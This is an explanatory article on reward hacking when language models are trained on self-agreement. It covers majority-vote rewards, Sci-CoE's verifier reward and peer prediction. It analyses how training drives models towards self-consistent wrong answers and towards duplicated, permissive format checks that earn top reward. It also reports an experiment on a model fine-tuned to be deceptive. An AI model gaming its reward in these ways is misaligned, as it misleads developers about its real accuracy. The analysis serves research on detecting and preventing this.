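# Reward hacking through consensus rewards in self-evolving language model training

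## Training a language model on agreement instead of answers

A consensus reward scores a language model's outputs only by how much they agree with one another, without comparing them to a reference answer. Researchers use such rewards to train models on questions that have no reference answers. However, outputs can become more alike without becoming more accurate, so training can raise the score while the answers fail to improve or get worse. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising a measured reward without improving the quality it is meant to measure.

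### Learning from a group of samples

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. The same question can therefore get different answers on different tries. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by sampling a group of outputs for one question, scoring them, and adjusting the model's parameters so that outputs scoring above the group's average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely.

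A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average. If the outputs in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_G, output i gets the advantage

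Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. Say the model answers a question eight times and two answers are right, earning 1 each while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then raises or lowers the probability of every token in an output according to that one number, which means that a lucky guess at the end of muddled reasoning strengthens the muddle too. GRPO also clips each update so that it cannot move probabilities too far at once, and usually adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

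If all eight answers earn 1, or all eight earn 0, every reward equals the mean, so the differences and the standard deviation are all zero. Implementations then set the advantage to zero to avoid dividing by zero, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward contributes no gradient in this case. Only the drift penalty, if there is one, still affects the model. This happens often in practice. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University found that the share of questions with uniformly correct samples kept growing during training, so fewer questions in each batch contributed to the gradient from the reward. They sampled extra questions and discarded those whose answers all earned the same reward. This last addition to their recipe raised the score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

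A group of identical answers mostly wastes computing time when the scores come from true answers. If the scores come from agreement instead, the group gets full marks even when its answer is wrong, and the reward does not push the model away from that answer.

### Why labels run out

DAPO and DeepSeekMath both relied on questions with known answers. A mathematics problem comes with its solution, or a programming task with tests that the program must pass, so each response can be scored by checking it against the solution or the tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

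Many fields have no ready supply of reliable answers. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of clinical diagnostics and aerospace engineering, where writing one reliable label takes an expert's time and knowledge. According to *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026), many scientific questions have several valid routes to a solution, and judging one requires following its intermediate logic as well as checking the final answer. More money could in principle solve these problems, but it may not solve one raised in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). As models reach or pass human expertise in a specialised field, fewer and fewer people can supply a trustworthy answer.

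The same paper sorts the substitutes by where the reward comes from. Some methods reward confidence, using the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens. Others get the reward from outside the model, for instance by running code or testing predictions against ordinary unlabelled text. Consensus rewards use agreement across several outputs, and all assume that consistency tends to go with correctness.

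### Two ways to score agreement

The simplest consensus reward began as a way to answer questions without any additional training. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model reason through each question many times and kept the most frequent final answer. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

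Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the vote into a reward. The most frequent answer in the group becomes the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct because the outputs agree on it, and then

rᵢ = 1 if answer i equals the pseudo-label, and 0 otherwise.

This is the majority-vote reward, although the winning answer needs only more votes than any other, not a strict majority. Suppose the model samples eight answers, and five are 7, two are 3 and one is 9. The pseudo-label is 7, so each 7 gets an advantage of +0.77 and each of the other three answers gets −1.29. If 7 is right, the update is as good as one from a true label. If 3 is right, the update penalizes each of the two correct answers more strongly than it rewards each incorrect 7.

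Voting can pick the right answer even when most samples are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. If its errors are scattered over many values, the correct answer still gets the most votes. But if 40% of samples make the same mistake, that mistake is likely to win, and drawing more samples makes this more likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. One is noise from drawing a limited number of answers, which a larger sample reduces. The other is bias in the answer the model would favour given unlimited samples, and they note that in general nobody can identify this bias without outside supervision.

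A vote also needs answers short enough to compare. Two numbers match or they don't; two explanations of a chemical mechanism are harder. He, Feng and colleagues therefore have the model write two kinds of output for each unlabelled science question. As solver it writes N candidate solutions, and as verifier it writes M verification strategies, which are short procedures in plain language for checking a solution, such as testing a physical property or working backwards from the result. A separate, fixed language model acts as judge. It applies each strategy to each solution and returns 1 for accept or 0 for reject. The verdicts fill a table E with one row per solution and one column per strategy, and a solution's reward is the share of strategies it passes:

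rᵢ = (Eᵢ₁ + Eᵢ₂ + … + Eᵢ_M) / M

A made-up example for the table is the question of how long a stone takes to fall 20 metres. The true answer is about 2.0 seconds.

| Solution | Is the unit one of time? | Does the time, put back into the formula, give 20 m? | Is the time positive? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4.1 s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −2.0 s | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

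The right solution ranks first because two of the three strategies rejected at least one row. The unit check accepts every row, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The strategies also earn rewards, partly from the same table, so training shapes the checks as well as the solutions.

(Sci-CoE trains with PPO, not GRPO, so a column of identical scores does not cancel out exactly. Once PPO's second network has learned to expect the uniform score, though, the advantage shrinks towards zero there too.)

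### Who sets, solves and checks

The term "self-evolving", common in this field, means that a model supplies part of its own training material, whether questions, scores or both, learns from it, and usually repeats the cycle. This involves setting questions, solving them and checking the solutions. One network can do several of these tasks under different instructions, or copies of it can each take one task and train separately.

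Methods differ in how much of the training process the model supplies. TTRL uses the questions from an existing test but not the answers, yet it raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes and solves programming tasks, but the score comes from running the code, so it is not a consensus reward. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed that outside check. A second copy of the model invents the questions, and a vote determines their labels. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a question-setter, a solver and a judge together.

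| Method | First appeared | Where the questions come from | What scores a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL (Zuo and colleagues) | April 2025 | An existing test, answers withheld | Majority vote |
| *Absolute Zero* | May 2025 | The model | Running the code |
| SeRL (Fang and colleagues) | May 2025 | The model, starting from 500 given questions | Majority vote |
| R-Zero (Huang and colleagues) | August 2025 | A second copy of the model | Majority vote |
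| Sci-CoE (He and colleagues) | February 2026 | Existing science questions, a small share of them labelled | Share of verification strategies passed, after a first stage with true answers |
| J-Zero (Chu and colleagues) | August 2026 | A question-setting copy of the model | A judge that trains alongside |

Chu and colleagues ask where new information would enter the last arrangement if every signal comes from one model. They address this by training the judge on pairs of responses whose ranking they infer from how each response was produced, without using the judge. The same concern applies to the voting methods, where one network writes the answers and grades them by how often it repeats them.

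### Three measurements

Reward hacking shows up as a gap between reward and accuracy. Suppose that over a training run the average majority-vote reward climbs from 0.6 to 1.0 while accuracy against hidden true answers drops from 50% to 10%. The model has become very good at agreeing with itself. The term "reward hacking" doesn't imply intent, since training simply reinforces whatever raises the reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) points out that a model can earn the highest possible score by giving the same response to every question. Reward and accuracy often rise together early in training, so a rising reward alone doesn't prove hacking. Telling the cases apart requires true answers, which experimenters withhold from training for this purpose but real users of these methods may not have.

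Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible outputs. For probabilities p, it is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Four answers at 25% each have an entropy of 2 bits, one answer at 97% and three at 1% each have about 0.24, and a single certain answer has 0. Entropy can be high over tokens but low over final answers. After one of their runs collapsed, Shafayat and colleagues found that the model produced nearly random text followed by the same stock answer, so the final answers had almost no entropy.

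Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n; they then average over questions. With 2 correct answers in 10 samples, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 0.78. Compare a model that gives the same answer every time and is right on a fifth of the questions. Its pass@1 is also 0.20, but so is its pass@5, because further tries only repeat the first. Variety pays at large k: for one of their models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a sampling temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, where a higher temperature makes the samples more varied.

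### Agreement as evidence and as target

Agreement between a model's samples is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the samples tend to repeat the same mistakes. If a model is right half the time on every question and otherwise picks evenly among ten wrong answers, two independent samples agree on the right answer 25% of the time and on the same wrong answer 2.5% of the time. When they agree, the odds are ten to one that they are right. If a model instead always gives the same answer to a given question and is right on half the questions, the second sample adds no information, and the odds that the agreed answer is right are even.

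Similarly, passing a verification check is evidence that a solution is correct only if a wrong solution would probably have failed it. He, Feng and colleagues describe the failure as "high agreement without genuine discrimination" and attribute it to shared errors, permissive checks and repeated strategies.

A consensus reward is highest when all of the model's sampled answers to a question agree, so training pushes the model towards agreement on every question. This helps when the most common answer was already correct, and the early gains of the voting methods come largely from such questions. When the most common answer was wrong, the model loses its correct minority answers, along with the disagreement that might have exposed the error.

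## Why identical checks earn the highest agreement reward

Sci-CoE, the solver-verifier method of He and colleagues, trains verification strategies (the checks) as well as solutions, so the checks need their own reward. For most of training, that reward comes from the verdict table. A check scores well if it accepts the solutions that nearly all the checks accept and rejects the others. This works if most checks are good. But the reward also reaches its maximum whenever all the checks return the same verdicts, and the easiest way to get identical verdicts is to write the same simple check several times.

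### How Sci-CoE rewards a check

One network, with one set of parameters, writes both the solutions and the checks. It first trains on a small set of questions with known answers, between 1% and 10% of the data. In the second stage it has no answers, and the judge, a model with 235 billion parameters, supplies the verdicts. Solutions that pass more than 80% of the M strategies form the high-consensus set, S⁺, and the remaining solutions form S⁻. Strategy j then earns

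vⱼ = signⱼ × (share of the solutions in S⁻ that strategy j rejects)

where signⱼ is +1 if strategy j accepts every solution in S⁺ and −1 if it rejects even one of them. The best possible reward is 1 and the worst is −1. The model then updates on a batch that mixes solutions and strategies.

The first stage uses the same formula, except that S⁺ contains the solutions that match the known answer. In the second stage, S⁺ contains the solutions that more than 80% of the checks accept, so the formula scores the same checks that determine S⁺. He and colleagues expect the consensus term to fail on its own, so they add two terms computed from the wording of the strategies.

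(The paper's text says a pass rate must exceed 0.8, while its pseudocode also admits a rate of exactly 0.8. This sounds trivial but can reverse the rewards, as an example further on shows.)

### Four different checks and four copies

In this invented example, a question has four solutions, of which only s1 is correct, and four different checks. The rewards follow He and colleagues' formulas.

| Solution | Check A | Check B | Check C | Check D | Solver reward |
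|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| s2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| s3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| s4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| **Verifier reward** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | |

Only s1 clears the threshold, so S⁺ = {s1} and S⁻ = {s2, s3, s4}. All four checks accept s1 and get a positive sign. Check C rejects two of the three solutions in S⁻ and earns 2/3, while the others reject one each and earn 1/3. Each check accepts at least one wrong solution, but together they identify the right answer because they make different mistakes.

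Now suppose we replace them with four copies of one format check, such as "does the solution end with a number and a unit?" Three of the solutions have a unit, but s4 does not.

| Solution | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Solver reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| s2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| s3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| s4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| **Verifier reward** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

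S⁺ now contains s1, s2 and s3, and S⁻ contains only s4. Every copy accepts all of S⁺ and rejects all of S⁻, so each earns the maximum reward. The average verifier reward has risen from 0.42 to 1, but two wrong solutions now get full marks.

The format check gives the same verdicts as check A. Check A earned 1/3 in the first table because checks B, C and D excluded s2 and s3 from S⁺. It would also earn 1/3 in the first stage of training, where the known answer would exclude them. It earns three times as much when all the other checks are copies of it.

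### When every check gets full marks

The example illustrates a general rule. All the checks earn the maximum reward if and only if their columns in the verdict table are identical and contain at least one rejection. He and colleagues do not state this rule, but it follows from their formula in a few lines.

Suppose first that every check earns 1. To earn 1, a check must have a positive sign, so it accepts all of S⁺. It must also reject all of S⁻, which must contain at least one solution. Its verdict is therefore 1 on every solution in S⁺ and 0 on every solution in S⁻. Since S⁺ and S⁻ are the same for every check, all the columns are identical, and each contains at least one 0.

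Now suppose that the columns are identical and reject something. Every solution then has a pass rate of 1 or 0, because the checks either all accept it or all reject it. The solutions at 1 form S⁺ and those at 0 form S⁻. Each check accepts all of the first set and rejects all of the second, so each earns 1. ∎

The proof does not depend on whether the checks are correct. Four accurate checks would each accept s1 and reject the other three solutions, so their columns would match and each would earn 1. Four copies of the format check also earn 1, although they would teach the solver to write units, while the accurate checks would teach it to be right. Taken literally, the formula also gives a reward of 1 to each of four checks that reject everything. Every solution then gets 0, and S⁺ is empty, so no check can have rejected a member of it.

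The reward does not penalize accuracy, but it can favor copying when checks are imperfect, as most are. Suppose each check accepts every correct solution but also 30% of wrong ones. If four such checks make their mistakes independently, each earns about 0.71 on average, and a wrong solution passes all four less than 1% of the time. If the model instead writes one of them four times, the verifier's reward rises, because on a question with three wrong solutions each copy earns 1 about 97% of the time. But the solver's reward becomes much less reliable, because a wrong solution now passes all four checks 30% of the time.

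### The lone accurate check

When most of the checks are alike, a more accurate one can earn a lower reward. Suppose nine of ten checks are copies of the format check and the tenth is perfectly accurate, accepting only s1. The wrong solutions s2 and s3 have a pass rate of 0.9, which puts them in S⁺. The accurate check rejects them, so its sign is negative. It also rejects s4, the only member of S⁻, so its reward is −1, the lowest possible. The nine format checks get 1 each. Training on this question would make format checks more likely and accurate ones less likely.

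With three accurate checks out of ten, the result reverses. The pass rate of s2 and s3 falls to 0.7, so they drop out of S⁺. The accurate checks then earn 1 each, and the format checks earn 1/3. With two accurate checks, the pass rate of s2 and s3 is 0.8, and the accurate checks earn 1 under the threshold rule in the paper's text but −1 under the rule in its pseudocode.

This example has two stable arrangements, one where nearly all the checks are accurate and one where nearly all are trivial. In both, checks of the rarer kind earn less. The mix of checks the model writes at the start determines which arrangement training moves towards, so the labelled first stage has to make accurate checks common enough for the second stage to reinforce them. A model might write good checks for mechanics but mostly trivial ones for organic chemistry, and training could then move it towards accurate checks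 in the first subject and trivial checks in the second.

### Why an unsure verifier becomes permissive

Copying is one way to raise the reward. The sign in the formula creates a second pressure, towards checks that reject very little.

Let p be the probability that a check accepts every solution in S⁺, and r the share of S⁻ that it rejects. If r is the same either way, the check earns r with probability p and −r otherwise, so its expected reward is

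p·r − (1 − p)·r = (2p − 1)r.

When p is below one half, this is negative, and a check that doesn't become more reliable can reduce its loss only by rejecting less, with the loss reaching zero at r = 0.

A single wrong rejection turns the sign negative, so p can easily fall below one half. If S⁺ contains eight solutions and a careful check accepts each independently with probability 0.9, it accepts all eight only 43% of the time. If it also rejects 90% of S⁻, its expected reward is about −0.13. A lax check that accepts each of the eight with probability 0.99 and rejects only 20% of S⁻ has an expected reward of about +0.17.

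The penalty can also score a worse check above a better one. A check that rejects all of S⁻ but wrongly rejects one member of S⁺ earns −1. A check that rejects all of S⁺ and accepts all of S⁻ earns 0, because the negative sign multiplies the share of S⁻ rejected, which is zero.

He and colleagues describe this pressure in words, but the expected-reward formula and the numbers above are not theirs. They write that because missing a single correct solution brings a negative reward, the verifier can exploit conservative or superficial strategies such as trivial format checks. The pressure is strongest in the labelled stage, where S⁺ depends on the true answer, so any check can reject a member of S⁺ and be penalised. In the unlabelled stage, S⁺ depends on M. With four checks, a solution must pass all of them to clear 0.8, so no check can reject a member of S⁺. Penalties become possible with five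 checks if a rate of exactly 0.8 counts, and with six if it does not.

A permissive check can look reasonable. In one example from He and colleagues, a solution gives six plates for a separation column, where the reference answer is seven. One strategy reviews the steps broadly and accepts the solution because the material balances and a rough estimate of the number of stages seem plausible. Another recalculates stage by stage and correctly rejects it. But if most of the other strategies for that question resembled the first, the six-plate solution would enter S⁺ and the second strategy would receive the penalty.

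### What the paper's own argument covers

He et al. argue that collapse is a danger by using a simpler objective than the one they train on. In their equation 12, the verifier maximises the average acceptance rate, which is the probability that a randomly drawn check accepts a randomly drawn solution. Checks that accept everything maximise this rate. They conclude that a verifier can earn nearly the highest consensus reward by repeating the same few strategies (low entropy) and giving verdicts that barely distinguish one solution from another.

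The conclusion is right, but the simplified objective has a different maximum from the reward that Sci-CoE trains on. If every check accepts every solution, S⁻ is empty, and the reward is an average over no solutions. The paper does not define the reward in this case. If it is zero, which is the natural choice, always-accept checks earn nothing. The actual reward favours checks that accept nearly every solution and consistently reject the same few. Format checks fit that description well, and He and colleagues saw simple format checks multiply when they trained on the consensus reward without their extra terms.

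They also point out that always-accept checks give every solution the same full marks, which leaves the solver nothing to learn from.

The two situations could occur in sequence during training, although the paper does not describe this. While some solutions still lack a unit, the solver can learn from copies of the format check. Once it has learned to add units, the copies accept everything and the solver's scores are all equal. If one check in ten then starts rejecting wrong solutions, their pass rate is still 0.9 and S⁻ is still empty, so the consensus term does not reward the change.

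### The same problem with human raters

Economists and computer scientists faced this problem long before anyone trained language models on agreement, because they wanted to pay people for reviews, image labels or peer grades without knowing the right answers. The field that studies such payments is called peer prediction, after a method that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004). The method pays each rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's. They proved that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no rater can gain by lying if the others are honest.

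These payment rules have a weakness, because honesty is usually not the only equilibrium. The simplest rule, output agreement, rewards two people for giving the same answer. The ESP Game used it to collect labels for more than a hundred million images. Two players saw the same picture, typed words, and scored when their words matched. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) point out that a player who recognises a woodcock may do better to type "bird", in case the other player doesn't know the species. They prove that output agreement has an equilibrium in which players report only what is common knowledge between them, and that no payment rule can guarantee anything more specific without assumptions about what the players know.

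Players can also agree in advance to ignore the picture. An equilibrium is uninformative if the reports do not depend on what anyone observed. Waggoner and Chen show that practically every scheme without verification has an uninformative equilibrium. If nobody else's report depends on the picture, looking at it cannot raise a player's score.

Uninformative equilibria also often give higher rewards than honest ones. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives the example of customers reviewing a plumber. A review earns $1.54 if it is positive and matches another customer's, $2.62 if it is negative and matches, and nothing if the two differ. Customers expect good service 75% of the time. If the others are honest, a customer earns about a dollar more by being honest too. But these figures imply that customers who are all honest average about $1.40 each. If they all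 write "good" regardless of the service, each gets $1.54, and if they all write "bad", each gets $2.62. Honest customers sometimes earn nothing because their experiences differ and their reviews don't match. The four different checks in the first table lost reward for the same reason.

Experiments with people have had mixed results: participants reported truthfully in some studies and colluded on uninformative reports in another. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) mentions a model in which higher-earning strategies gradually spread. Reinforcement learning of language models is closer to this model than to the way a reviewer might weigh up strategies. Work with the model found truthful reporting considerably more stable when the payment rule makes it the best-paid strategy.

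### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a payment rule that does this for yes-or-no judgements. It needs each rater to judge several items. A rater's payment for an item is

R = A − B

where A is 1 if the rater agrees with a second rater on that item and 0 otherwise. B is how often the two would be expected to agree by chance, estimated from their reports on other items that they did not both judge.

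Shnayder and colleagues give an example in which one rater judges items 1 and 2, and another judges items 2, 3 and 4 (renumbered here). Both report "yes" on item 2, so A = 1. The first rater reports "no" on item 1, and the second reports "no" on item 3 and "yes" on item 4. These unrelated reports match half the time, so B = 0.5 and the payment is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both raters had said "yes" to everything, B would have been 1 and the payment 0.

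Tossing coins does no better, since coin tosses match equally often on shared and unrelated items. Honest effort earns a positive payment on average. If both raters judge correctly 90% of the time and half the items are good, they agree on a shared item 82% of the time and on unrelated items 50% of the time, so the expected payment is 0.32. The general formula is 2(2p − 1)²·P(good)·P(bad), where p is the raters' accuracy. (Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula omits the factor of 2, which doesn't affect their argument.) The payment shrinks towards zero when nearly all the items are good or nearly all are bad, because honest raters then agree almost as often on unrelated items as on shared ones.

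They prove that full effort and honest reporting give every rater the highest payment of any equilibrium. The proof assumes that the items look alike beforehand and that raters don't know which ones will determine B. Extending the rule to more than two possible answers also requires that when one rater observes an answer, every other answer becomes less likely for the second rater. Shnayder and colleagues tested this condition on 325,523 peer grades from online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more. Accept-or-reject verdicts don't need the condition because they have only two possible answers, but a judge that scored solutions from 1 to 5 would probably fail to meet it.

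### The correction applied to the verdict table

None of these papers covers verification strategies, but the correction is easy to apply to the earlier example, with the checks as raters and the solutions as items. For each pair of checks, the corrected agreement is the share of solutions on which they agree, minus the rate at which their verdicts match when the two verdicts are for different solutions.

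| Four checks | Average consensus reward | Agreement on the same solution | Agreement across different solutions | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | Undefined | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Copies of the format check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Perfectly accurate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The four different checks | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.03 |

The correction removes the reward for accepting every solution, but copies of the format check still score exactly as well as four perfect checks. The copies agree because they all respond to the same real feature of each solution, its format, rather than to its correctness. With many solutions, the corrected score for identical checks approaches 2a(1 − a), where a is the share of solutions they accept. The score is highest when they accept half. If only a tenth of the solutions were correct, identical trivial checks that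 accepted half of all solutions would score 0.50, while perfect checks would score 0.18.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that a better payment formula cannot rule this out in general. In its main example, students grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay to judge its quality, or glance at its length and formatting, which takes hardly any effort and gives everyone the same result. Earlier proofs, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's, assume that the rater has only one thing to observe. Gao and colleagues prove that when there are two, every payment rule that uses only the reports, without prior knowledge of how the observations are distributed, has settings in which honest grading is not the best equilibrium for everyone. If careful reading takes effort, then in some settings every student would be better off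 grading by length.

The proof considers two kinds of observation and assumes that the irrelevant one earns the higher reward. This is possible because the rule uses only the reports, which don't reveal which kind of observation they are based on. The proof doesn't show that this always happens, and honest grading can still earn the most if quality produces much stronger agreement than length does. For a language model, the closest equivalent to effort is difficulty. A check on the units is easy to write and easy for the judge to apply consistently, unlike a check that catches a subtle error in a derivation.

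### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have applied a newer version of peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, both before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant scores

log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer).

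If seeing the second answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, the score is log 0.6 − log 0.2 = log 3, or about 1.1. Like Dasgupta and Ghosh's B, the subtraction ensures that an answer earns nothing for helping to predict what the expert already expected.

To test the method, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to be deceptive, then trained it on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even with an expert of only 0.135 billion parameters. They also prove that honest answers form the equilibrium with the highest reward if all the models share the same prior beliefs, an assumption they call unrealistic. Without that assumption, they prove that the result still holds approximately if the pools of participants and experts are large and varied.

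The theorem has two limits that matter for self-training. First, it defines "honest" as reporting the answer the model privately arrived at, so if all the participants arrive at the same wrong answer, honest reporting repeats it. Second, it treats the experts as players whose predictions are part of the equilibrium. If every participant switched to one stock answer, an expert that had adjusted would already predict it, and the score would be zero. But a fixed expert might not expect the stock answer until it had seen one copy, and would then give credit for predicting the next. Qiu and colleagues computed their 120,000 training pairs in advance, so the experiment did not test whether a model would learn to exploit a fixed expert over many rounds.

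### Paying for a few trusted answers

Gao and colleagues' way out is to check some of the reports against a trusted source, such as a teaching assistant who grades a random sample of the essays. On the rest, every student gets the same flat payment, whatever they report. A student then has reason to read carefully if

(chance of a spot check) × (extra reward for an accurate report when checked) > cost of reading.

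Suppose the effort of reading an essay is worth 1 point, and an accurate report earns 10 points more than a lazy one when the teaching assistant checks it. Then checking just over a tenth of the essays is enough to make reading worthwhile, whatever the other students do.

Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the general-purpose peer-prediction rules they survey, paying for agreement on the unchecked essays never reduces the number of spot checks needed and can increase it. When everyone else grades by length, a payment for agreement gives each student a reason to do the same, which a flat payment does not. The spot checks then have to outweigh that reason as well as the effort of reading.

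Dasgupta and Ghosh find that, under their own rule, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium if every item has even a small chance of going to a trusted rater who reports truthfully and is right more often than not. But their raters observe only one thing, so they cannot coordinate on length or formatting.

Sci-CoE also has trusted answers, but it uses them only in its first stage. If a format check began to spread in the second stage, nothing in the reward would test it against a known answer.

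## What happened when solvers and verifiers were trained on agreement

Copied checks can earn the highest consensus reward, but a model might never discover this during training. He and colleagues tested whether it would by training a version of Sci-CoE on the consensus term alone, without the two terms that depend on the wording of the strategies. The checks in that version did become more alike, but it is much less clear that this made the solutions worse.

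### Checks in dense clusters

The experiments started from small open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The first stage used 4,000 labelled questions, 1,000 each from physics, biology, chemistry and mathematics. The second stage used 18,000 or 30,000 questions without answers, from a wider range of subjects, including medicine and economics. The judge, Qwen3-235B, is about thirty times as large as Qwen3-8B.

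He and colleagues compared the checks using an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together, and plotted the strategies in two dimensions. The untrained model's strategies lay far from their common centre and mostly had low consensus scores. The scores rose after the labelled stage, but the strategies still pointed in a narrow range of directions. Further training on the plain consensus reward gave most strategies high scores and packed them into a few dense clusters. The model kept writing the same over-simple checks, such as checking the answer's format. With the two extra terms, the strategies spread out evenly and their consensus scores stayed fairly high.

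The formula predicts this, but He and colleagues do not say what share of the strategies were format checks. The even spread in the last version is also weak evidence, because that version rewarded this kind of spread. The clusters don't have that problem, since the plain reward doesn't refer to wording. However, the strategies already covered a narrow range when the second stage began, so training on agreement may have caused only part of the clustering.

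### Two questions out of 198

He and colleagues measured accuracy on three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in fourteen subjects, and UGPhysics consists of undergraduate physics problems. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent, with 18,000 questions in the unlabelled stage:

| Training | GPQA-Diamond | Correct out of 198 | MMLU-Pro | UGPhysics |
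|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.62 | 122 | 63.19 | 31.76 |
| Labelled stage only | 62.63 | 124 | 63.27 | 32.03 |
| Plain consensus reward only | 58.08 | 115 | 63.00 | 31.61 |
| Labelled stage, then plain reward | 63.13 | 125 | 63.27 | 32.07 |
| Labelled stage, then diversity-aware reward | 64.14 | 127 | 63.53 | 32.46 |

He and colleagues write that the diversity-aware reward "significantly outperforms" the plain one. On GPQA-Diamond the gap is two questions out of 198. The standard error of a score near 64% on that test is about 3.4 points, or nearly seven questions, so the gap could easily be luck. On MMLU-Pro the gap is 0.26 points, or roughly 31 questions out of 12,000. All three gaps point the same way, which is some evidence of a real improvement, but there is only one score per version and no measure of how much it would vary if they repeated the training. The evidence that the checks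 became homogeneous is therefore stronger than the evidence that making them more diverse raises accuracy.

Training with the plain reward also added little to the labelled stage, though it didn't undo it. After 18,000 more questions, the solver gave one more correct answer on GPQA-Diamond, gained 0.04 points on UGPhysics and made no gain on MMLU-Pro. A solver that learns from uninformative checks should stall, and this one roughly did.

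Skipping the labelled stage gave much worse results. The model trained on plain agreement from the start answered ten fewer GPQA-Diamond questions correctly than the model that saw labels first, and seven fewer than the untrained model. This fits the idea that the initial mix of checks decides which way training goes, but the plots don't include this version, so they don't show whether its checks collapsed. He and colleagues also report that 400 labelled questions are enough for a useful start, but the model trained that way scored 62.12% on GPQA-Diamond, one more correct answer than the untrained model.

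Results at other sizes are mixed, even with the diversity-aware reward. For four models from the newer Qwen3.5 family, this is how the GPQA-Diamond score changed between the end of the labelled stage and the end of training on 18,000 unlabelled questions:

| Parameters | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | +9 |
| 2 billion | +2 |
| 4 billion | −1 |
| 9 billion | −4 |

The gain for the smallest model mostly reversed a loss of seven questions in the labelled stage. He and colleagues suggest that the training questions, which they had chosen to suit older models, were too easy for the largest one.

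Qwen3-8B was also tested directly as a verifier, on three benchmarks of judging other models' answers. After full training with 30,000 unlabelled questions, it scored 0.6 to 1.0 points higher than before. The results omit the plain-reward version, which would have helped show whether clustered checks go with worse verification.

### The judge's contribution

In Sci-CoE's unlabelled stage, the model in training writes strategies for checking solutions, and the 235-billion-parameter judge applies them. He and colleagues tried two alternatives. In one, the judge scored the solutions directly, without any strategies. In the other, Qwen3-8B both wrote and applied the strategies. Both left the model worse than no training. It scored 58.08% on GPQA-Diamond with direct judging and 59.60% with self-judging, and had small losses on the other two benchmarks.

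Self-judging beat direct judging by only three questions, and both methods failed. Sci-CoE takes this lead as a sign that written strategies are valuable in themselves, but it seems safer to conclude that they helped only in combination with a strong judge. If so, Sci-CoE's gains don't show that a model can improve by agreeing with itself, because a much larger model supplied every verdict. That larger model also graded the final test answers on UGPhysics.

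### Tests that a computer can run

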